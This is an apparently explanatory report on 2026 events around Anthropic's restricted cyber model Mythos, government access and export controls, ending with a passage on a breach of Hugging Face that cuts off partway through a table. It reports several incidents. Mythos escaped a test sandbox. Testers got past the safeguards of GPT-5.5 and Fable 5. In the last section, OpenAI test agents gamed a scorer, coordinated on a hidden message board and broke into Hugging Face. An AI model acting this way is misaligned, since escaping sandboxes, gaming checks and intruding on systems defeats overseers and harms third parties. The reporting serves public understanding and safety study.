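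One reason for doubt was that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had begun to rise 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company divided the trend. Anthropic credited human researchers with the improvement but acknowledged that it could give little public evidence for this because the details were sensitive. It had told some outside reviewers more. The public therefore had to trust the company and a few reviewers about whether Anthropic's AI was speeding up its own development, which is the situation Kokotajlo objected to.

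Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained, but warned that its rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because it was so capable. In one test, the model got out of an isolated environment and emailed the researcher in charge, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Before letting staff use an early version widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that it wouldn't damage internal systems, the first time it had held such a review. Anthropic then used the model internally for six weeks before announcing it.

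### A head start for defenders

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from broad release because it decided that broad access would help attackers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this, since the company judged the catastrophic risks that the policy covers to be low. Attackers and defenders both begin by looking for flaws in a program, so a filter that stops attackers can easily stop defenders too. Anthropic had no safeguards that it trusted to tell them apart, and it planned to test new ones on a less dangerous Opus model.

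In the meantime, Project Glasswing would let selected defenders use Mythos Preview to fix important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic named 11 participants besides itself, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, most of which it didn't name.

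The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. They agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use. The partners sent their requests through Anthropic's service or one of three large cloud platforms, so they could use the model without receiving its weights.

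Anthropic monitored those requests with classifiers for three kinds of possible misuse: writing computer worms, which almost never has an innocent purpose; building working attacks on known flaws, which is sometimes legitimate but could do serious harm; and searching for flaws, which is usually harmless. It blocked none of them, because it wanted trusted defenders to work freely. In models for the general public, it planned to block the worms and most of the attacks. Because the model had fewer users, Anthropic could put fewer limits on its outputs, as developers do with the helpful-only models they run in-house.

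Outside experts disagreed about how much of the restriction was necessary. The software developer Simon Willison supported it in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The security writer Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play", but according to The Next Web he also thought the people panicking about its implications were right. Later that month, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a somewhat less capable model, to thousands of defenders whose identities it had checked. A wider list reaches more of the people who need to repair software, but the developer must vet and watch more users.

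### From about 50 organisations to about 200

In late April Anthropic proposed giving roughly 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to about 120. Political Wire's *White House Opposes Plan to Expand Access to Mythos* (2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s original report that the White House opposed the plan. Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* reports that an administration official confirmed the opposition to Bloomberg.

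Officials worried about misuse. They also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without making the model less useful to the government. An Anthropic spokesperson denied this, telling Axios, "Compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

The two worries call for different rules. Officials who feared misuse should have objected only to careless organisations, but if they wanted to protect the government's own use, even a careful new user was a competitor. The White House wanted fewer outside users while it looked for ways to add government ones. It was considering an executive order that would bring Anthropic back into federal agencies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

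The reports describe officials telling Anthropic that they disagreed, but don't mention an order. On 2 June, after several weeks of working with the government and others, the company announced access for about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, more than twice as many as the White House had opposed five weeks earlier. Computing power is therefore unlikely to have been the main obstacle, unless Anthropic obtained a great deal of it in the meantime.

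Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains how the company chose the new organisations. The first group had included few organisations from power, water, health care, communications or hardware, so the second included more. Many of the newcomers maintain software that other organisations and governments rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. The new organisations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model.

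The list had grown from about 50 organisations to about 200 in eight weeks. The number of people with access must have been much larger, since several partners employ tens of thousands of engineers, but Anthropic didn't say how many of them used the model.

### How governments got in

The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American ones, was an early user. Axios' *Scoop* on the agency reported that it was one of the organisations Anthropic hadn't named. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which was then arguing in court that using Anthropic's tools endangered national security. One of Axios' sources said others in the department were also using the model.

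In early June the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations (summarised in Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*). Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. They left it unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only adapted the model.

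Attacking foreign networks seems inconsistent with a project Anthropic described as purely defensive, although neither of the prohibitions it defended against the Pentagon concerned hacking, and the NSA may have had different terms from other users. If the report is right, Anthropic was helping one state use a model it considered too dangerous for the public. The launch announcement had mentioned only discussions with American officials about the model's offensive and defensive capabilities.

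The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American banks, power plants and other essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks, got Mythos Preview at least six weeks after an agency that breaks into computers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA had no access, though Anthropic had briefed it on the model. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, but Axios didn't know whether that was the reason. It received full access in June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), but the White House still hadn't told it clearly how to use the model.

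The British institute inspected the model before its launch and published its findings. This inspection may have led to wider use. Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to the model through the institute.

Japan sought access to Mythos through the US government. *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* reported that the Japanese government had asked the United States to let the country's three largest banks use the model. On 12 May, officials from the banks met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was visiting Tokyo. Bessent told the Japanese finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, that Japan's government and companies would get access within two weeks, according to her account in Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026). Anthropic, a private company, did not announce its decision to expand the project until 2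 June, three weeks after Bessent told Katayama about it. Katayama then said that the Japanese government and several financial institutions were among the new users, Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026) reported.

The European Union had more trouble getting access. By May the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without obtaining the model, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warning that once the Commission's enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act began in August, it would make sure it received access to Mythos if needed.

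At the start of June, Anthropic agreed to let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, join Glasswing (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep its access secure (Agence Europe, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). The Commission didn't confirm that ENISA had access until 10 September, and by then the agency was getting a successor model, Mythos 5 (Newman, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, 2026).

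| Government body | Kind of access | When |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | To inspect | Before the launch on 7 April |
| US Commerce Department's testing centre | To inspect | By 21 April, reportedly |
| US National Security Agency | To use, reportedly including offensive work | By 21 April |
| Japanese government | To use | Announced 2 June |
| CISA | To use | June |
| ENISA | To test | Offered by 1 June; began with the successor model by September |

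The order in which these governments got access matches their relations with Anthropic and Washington more closely than their need for protection. European banks and power companies depend on much the same software as American and Japanese ones.

### Users nobody had approved

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on 7 April, the approved list's first day, and had used the model regularly since. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Bloomberg's source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside supplier and had no indication that the activity had spread further.

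There is strong evidence that outsiders used the model. The claim that they did no harm is less well supported, because it relies on the same anonymous source, who said the outsiders hadn't used the model for cybersecurity. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) repeats that statement without adding another source.

Each added organisation brings employees and suppliers whom Anthropic can't supervise directly. If each approved organisation independently had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one intrusion would be 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Keeping the weights on a few companies' computers limits the damage, because Anthropic can cut off an intruder who is sending requests but couldn't cut off someone who had copied the model.

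### Many flaws found, few fixed

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Anthropic's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

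Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview reported 6,202 flaws as high or critical severity. Security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 of them. About 91% were real, and 62% were confirmed as high or critical. If the rest are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 flaws of that severity.

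These outputs are much easier to check than most of what a self-improving AI would produce, because a security researcher can reproduce a flaw without trusting the model that reported it. But checking and fixing flaws both take human labour. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or about 14%. Each fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

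In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that the maintainers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them to find the flaws. It pointed out that maintainers normally have 90 days to act before a flaw becomes public, and that some fix flaws without announcing it. Still, it accepted that the small number of patches was partly "a genuine problem".

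The count of 75 covers only the open-source scan. The companies in Glasswing could repair their own code faster, and so could other businesses using a weaker model. In the three weeks after Anthropic began selling a security tool that ran on the public Claude Opus 4.7, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic said this was faster because customers were fixing their own software and didn't have to wait for volunteers. For much of the world's software, a shortage of people to make repairs was a bigger obstacle than lacking a model like Mythos Preview.

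A list of the confirmed flaws Mythos Preview has found is dangerous until they are fixed, because a thief who stole it could attack the software without using the model. Restricting who may use the model doesn't protect the list, which has to reach thousands of maintainers to do any good.

### How long the head start lasted

By 13 May, five weeks after the announcement, anyone could use a comparable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) cited the British institute's tests, in which GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts.

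OpenAI relied on filters to stop customers from misusing GPT-5.5. The British testers took six hours to develop a way around them that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the filters, but the testers couldn't confirm that the final version worked.

Mythos Preview soon pulled ahead again. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version, which Anthropic gave the institute, completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With only ten attempts each, this difference could be due to chance. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The report also gives an estimate from February that the length of the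 hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend.

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The British results suggest that one company had already matched the April version. Critics could reasonably conclude that the restriction gained little time, and The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might have held the model back because it lacked computing power. But the partners found thousands of flaws in those five weeks, and large companies could fix the flaws in their own software quickly. The volunteers who maintain open-source software benefited much less from the head start, because most of the flaws in their code were still unfixed when GPT-5.5 went on sale.

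### Whether the warning kept people out or drew them in

Anthropic says it restricted the model because of its own tests, so public alarm probably didn't cause the restriction, though alarm may have strengthened it later. White House officials cited misuse when they objected to the 70 new organisations, and ENISA had to agree on secure arrangements before it could start.

The warning's effect on demand is easier to see. An administration official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*). The official cited the Energy Department as an example because it feared Chinese attacks on the electricity grid. A second official accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" and said its "cyber weapon" was winning it friends in the government. In banking, the model had prompted a series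 of warnings from regulators and policymakers by the time the Japanese banks were about to get it (Reuters, *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks*, 2026).

Organizations wanted this model because of the same ability that made it dangerous. A bank that hears an AI can break into old banking software has to find its own flaws before a thief does, and that AI is the best tool for finding them. The need becomes more urgent as more people get access, since any of them might leak or misuse the model. Other dangerous abilities wouldn't attract defenders in the same way. If Anthropic had warned that a model could help design biological weapons, Japan's banks would have had no reason to ask for it.

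The restriction may have added to the demand. Japanese banks and the European Commission kept asking for Mythos Preview in late May, even though they could already buy GPT-5.5. But they also had practical reasons to prefer it. Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview without filters that might interrupt legitimate work, and its newer version did better in the British tests.

Feynman expected that people who had benefited from a boxed AI would press its keepers for more. Here much of the pressure came from people who had only heard what the model could do. They asked to use it, and none wanted Anthropic to set it free or hand over the weights. Anthropic could therefore grant one request after another and keep control of the model, although it lost some control over who might misuse it.

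Anthropic also never intended to keep the list short. On 2 June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If the list kept doubling every four weeks, it would grow from 200 to 200,000 in about 40 weeks, within the 6 to 12 months in which Anthropic expected many rivals to catch up. In October the company opened three tiers of access to its strongest models, and security teams could apply for the tier that suited their work.

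## The US government chooses who may use new models, June and July 2026

Anthropic chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview, even when the White House objected. On 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials a role in such decisions, though companies' participation was voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different law to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

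### The order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.

The signed version of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to prepare a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, and would work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who got it early.

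News reports, including PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), described this as a review before public release. In the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. Under that wording, in a restricted release like that of Mythos Preview, officials could have had the model before Apple or Microsoft did, and could have helped decide whether those companies got it.

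The order barred officials from reading that section as authorizing mandatory licensing. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House also said on social media that it wasn't overseeing AI models and called such oversight overreach. But the clause limited only what officials could do under that section, and they kept their powers under every other law.

### Why a ban on foreigners removed the models for all

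Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing could use it.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic gave foreigners access without a licence, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*.

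Americans could still legally use both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, because the ban also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of those people were foreign and a check caught 99% of them, a million would still have had access, and the company could have faced penalties for each one.

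The ban on foreign employees matters most for a company that keeps a model in-house. Anthropic couldn't have complied by limiting Fable 5 to its engineers, because some of its engineers are foreign. A government that can impose such a ban can decide who sees a model's outputs inside the company as well as outside it.

### How using a model became an export

The Commerce Department didn't publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought it was most likely relying on the Export Administration Regulations, which the department administers under a 2018 law. These regulations cover information as well as goods. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner in California, the law treats that as an export to the person's home country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately,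 without asking for public comment. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

It is less clear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Rozenshtein considered three possibilities:

- The model weights fit the law best. But they stay on the provider's servers when a customer sends a request, so a control on weights would affect foreign employees and hardly any customers.
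- Some outputs might count as controlled technology, such as information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking those outputs, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters didn't work.
- Any use of the running model might count. This matches the order Anthropic described, but export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to such use, which suggests that its members thought the existing law didn't reach it.

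Rozenshtein still found the legal basis plausible, and stronger than the one for the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They cited a rule about exports for "military intelligence end use" and asked what facts showed an unacceptable risk of such use. They also asked whether the department had consulted and given public notice, as Congress requires it to do before controlling an emerging technology.

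Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, said at a hearing in July that other agencies had conducted no review and that the law didn't require one for an "is informed" letter, S&P Global (2026) reported. An ordinary licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Fewer officials therefore had to agree to cut off a model with hundreds of millions of users than to approve an ordinary export licence.

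### What Amazon's researchers had found

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

Anthropic tested weaker models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had also set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. It said the researchers had got past the filters within that margin but hadn't got the model to do anything that only a Mythos-class model could do.

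In the government's version, given by Sacks and summarised by Rozenshtein, a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass.

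Nobody outside the government can settle this, because it hasn't published its assessment. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and said that such evaluations belonged to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government had treated the original safeguards as inadequate, but according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both those and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

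Officials may have had other reasons. They were reportedly worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Such access would be much more serious than the bypass, and Anthropic's tests of weaker models wouldn't address that risk.

### Two approved lists on 26 June

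Anthropic and the government negotiated daily for two weeks. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick wrote on 26 June that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, but he didn't mention Fable 5. Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations and kept negotiating for its other partners, including the foreign ones.

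The government had therefore allowed the version with fewer safeguards to return first. This makes sense if officials trusted a short list of users more than filters. Anthropic knows which organisations have Mythos 5, whereas someone who gets past Fable 5's filters could be anyone. But the intruders into Mythos Preview got in on its first day, so a short list doesn't guarantee that outsiders stay out either.

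OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol a few hours earlier the same day. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that only about 20 customers could use it, all approved by the administration, and that OpenAI didn't name them. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited the release at the government's request and had "shared" the partners' participation with officials, which is not the same as submitting them for approval. Techopedia supports the claim that approval was required. It cites a report of an internal OpenAI memo describing a plan to approve access customer by customer, and says that Lutnick had reportedly warned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, against a public release without prior approval.

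OpenAI's test results didn't justify such tight restrictions on Sol. The model had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some components of an attack, but it didn't build a complete working attack by itself, and OpenAI rated it below the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company did want a phased release, because tests can't cover every way people might use a model, but it planned to make Sol generally available within weeks. OpenAI had previously relied on its own tests of a model's capabilities to decide how widely to release it, but now a model could pass those tests and still need the government's agreement.

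In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that this kind of government process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI went along with the process because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release, and said it was working with officials on a repeatable process for later models.

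Both restrictions ended within three weeks. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. OpenAI received permission for a broad launch on 7 July, after CAISI ran further tests, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

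| | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Selected cyber defenders | The public | The public |
| What the government did | Required a licence for foreigners | Required a licence for foreigners | Asked OpenAI to limit the release |
| Who could use it meanwhile | Nobody outside, then some American organisations from 26 June | Nobody outside | About 20 approved customers |
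| End of the restriction | Controls lifted 30 June | Back on 1 July, after 19 days | Public on 9 July, after 13 days |

There is little visible evidence that the delays made the models safer. Fable 5 gained a filter against a technique that had exposed only capabilities weaker models also had. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported Altman as saying that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, but it is unclear whether he meant important changes or minor ones.

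Anthropic promised designated government agencies early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff to help test them and computing power for the work. It also proposed a common scale for scoring safeguard bypasses, based on how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. Anthropic drafted the scale after losing an argument about the severity of one bypass, so others should check its scoring. But with an agreed scale, the two sides would at least have had to identify which score they disagreed about.

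### Gold Eagle

On 14 July the administration launched Gold Eagle, the software-flaw clearinghouse that Trump's order had called for. The White House (2026) described it as a system for receiving and checking reports of flaws, avoiding duplicate scans and prioritizing the most urgent repairs. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* explains that the Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon and CISA. Project Glasswing's backlog of unfixed flaws had shown the need for such a system.

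Three days later, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that, according to an anonymous source, the Gold Eagle clearinghouse would also put the White House in charge of approving which companies could use new models. Two people told CNBC that the administration was already taking steps to make such decisions. A White House official denied this, saying that the government doesn't approve releases, that any testing is voluntary, and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

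The official documents don't support the claim about Gold Eagle itself. The order covers the clearinghouse and the choice of trusted partners in separate sections, and the launch announcement includes nothing about approving users. CNBC's source may have confused the two or described a plan that officials later dropped. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the claim but relies on CNBC's sources.

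The White House's denial is also unconvincing as a description of what had happened by then. The 19-day withdrawal of Fable 5 wasn't Anthropic's decision, and OpenAI had waited for the government's agreement before its broad launch. At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that is free to refuse a request may still have good reason to think that refusing will keep its product off the market.

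Gold Eagle has since shrunk. On 14 August, CISA described it as a way to sort reports and remove duplicates before they enter an existing system, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). That description does not include choosing who may use a model.

The voluntary framework governs that choice. The administration discussed it with leading developers on 4 August and decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. The list of trusted partners is also secret. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) sought government records under freedom of information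 law.

Under one reported provision, a company would keep its model in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, log access in detail, and limit use by its own employees, including engineers. The review could then work as a pause in internal deployment. But officials reportedly told companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch, and by then a company may have used a model in its research for weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If a company never plans to release a model, there is also no launch to trigger the review.

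While the framework and the partner list are secret, outsiders can't tell how much influence the government has over them. In October Anthropic invited security teams to apply for its three tiers of access, and the accord that AI companies had signed with Trump in September was voluntary. Both facts suggest that Anthropic is choosing its own users again, but it could run the same application process even if officials had to agree to the names.

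### The case for letting officials decide

A government can have intelligence that a developer lacks. If it learns that a hostile state has obtained access to a model, it may have to act before it can explain why. It can also test a model against systems that companies aren't allowed to access. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, Senator Mark Warner said on 11 June that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised test. The claim is Warner's account of a private briefing. He used it to argue for faster testing before release, which supports letting the government inspect models but not necessarily letting it choose who may use them.

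Developers also have a conflict of interest. Anthropic loses money when it withdraws a model, so it shouldn't be the only judge of whether a bypass is serious. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued just before the directive that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment shows unacceptable risks. If officials applied the same rule to every company, a cautious developer also wouldn't lose customers to a careless one.

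In June, however, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, although it could reproduce the behaviour in the Amazon report and British testers had got past an earlier version of its filters. Pete Hegseth, who was still fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the directive. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite, but a published standard would have made it easier for them to show otherwise.

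Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the action had "any factual basis". He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't share. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that more than a hundred executives and security experts signed a letter with him asking the government to reverse the ban, and complained that it had taken the best models from defenders. Stamos works for an AI security company and many of the signatories were Anthropic customers, but Anthropic's tests support his view of the bypass. He couldn't have judged the reported Chinese access from Amazon's research. The loss to defenders may have been smaller than the letter implied, since the directive didn't cover Anthropic's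 other models and Glasswing partners could presumably still use Mythos Preview.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, objected to how officials were choosing companies: "No law. No process. No oversight." Commerce did cite legal authority against Anthropic, even if it stretched that authority. Her complaint fits OpenAI's case better, because OpenAI described only a request, which a company can't easily challenge in court. The process was weak in both cases, since the public learned neither the criteria nor the names of the approved customers. Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee advanced AI, while Warner has introduced a bill that would require NSA review, with penalties. Either proposal would set the rules for developers in law.

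### Kimi K3 and the length of a head start

Sacks defended the action against Anthropic in June but was complaining about restrictions by July. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC reported had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beaten the American models on at least one independent benchmark. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote, adding that the rest of the world wouldn't follow American rules if Americans bogged themselves down. These views are compatible if he thinks the government should act against a single dangerous product but shouldn't review every product.

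Kimi K3 appeared 38 days after Fable 5's first release and eight days after GPT-5.6's. Moonshot must have done most of the work before June, so delays of 13 and 19 days can't explain how it caught up. The model is better evidence that the American lead was already short. A short lead also limits what a restriction can achieve, because Moonshot publishes its models' weights, and once people have downloaded them, no government can withdraw them or restrict them to approved users.

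In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated a gap about twice as long as the three months Sebastian Raschka calculated for overall performance in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). If a downloadable equivalent of Fable 5 arrives about 200 days after the original, the 19-day suspension covered about a tenth of that time. Kimi K2.7 could already do what Amazon's report described, so the gap had closed for that behaviour.

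A restriction therefore helps mainly by giving people time to make repairs before the gap closes. The list for Mythos 5 gave some defenders access while most attackers had none, but the directive of 12 June stopped both from using the new models. Sacks's worry applies more to repeated reviews than to one suspension. A 30-day review before each release would use up about a third of a three-month lead in the products people can buy. It would also slow the company's research if it limited the engineers' access to the model, but not otherwise. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, so Moonshot would face neither delay.

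## The Hugging Face breach: models that reached outside during in-house testing

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI let about 20 approved customers use GPT-5.6 Sol. The same day, AI agents (models that work through long tasks by themselves, using software tools) that it was testing in-house took control of a service on its research network. OpenAI received permission to offer Sol to everyone on 7 July, and within a week its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so nobody outside the company had been arguing about who should get it.

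### A test with unsolvable tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI gave the tasks to Sol and to the prototype. The prototype was about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI turned off the filters that stop customers from using its products for hacking. It relied instead on a sandbox with no direct internet connection.

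According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They set up an unauthorised message board inside OpenAI's systems, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. The agents found a way onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke in to look for them.

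METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation and without payment. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The reason the agents most often gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, but only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI didn't cover its safeguards, so their account has much more on what the agents did than on why nobody stopped them.

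OpenAI's training had partly taught the prototype to behave this way. Agents sometimes completed tasks correctly by exploiting the computers they were working on, and the training process rewarded them for it. Such probing became more common as training went on, but OpenAI discovered the trend only when it reviewed the records after the breach.

### Six weeks of warnings

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
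|---|---|---|
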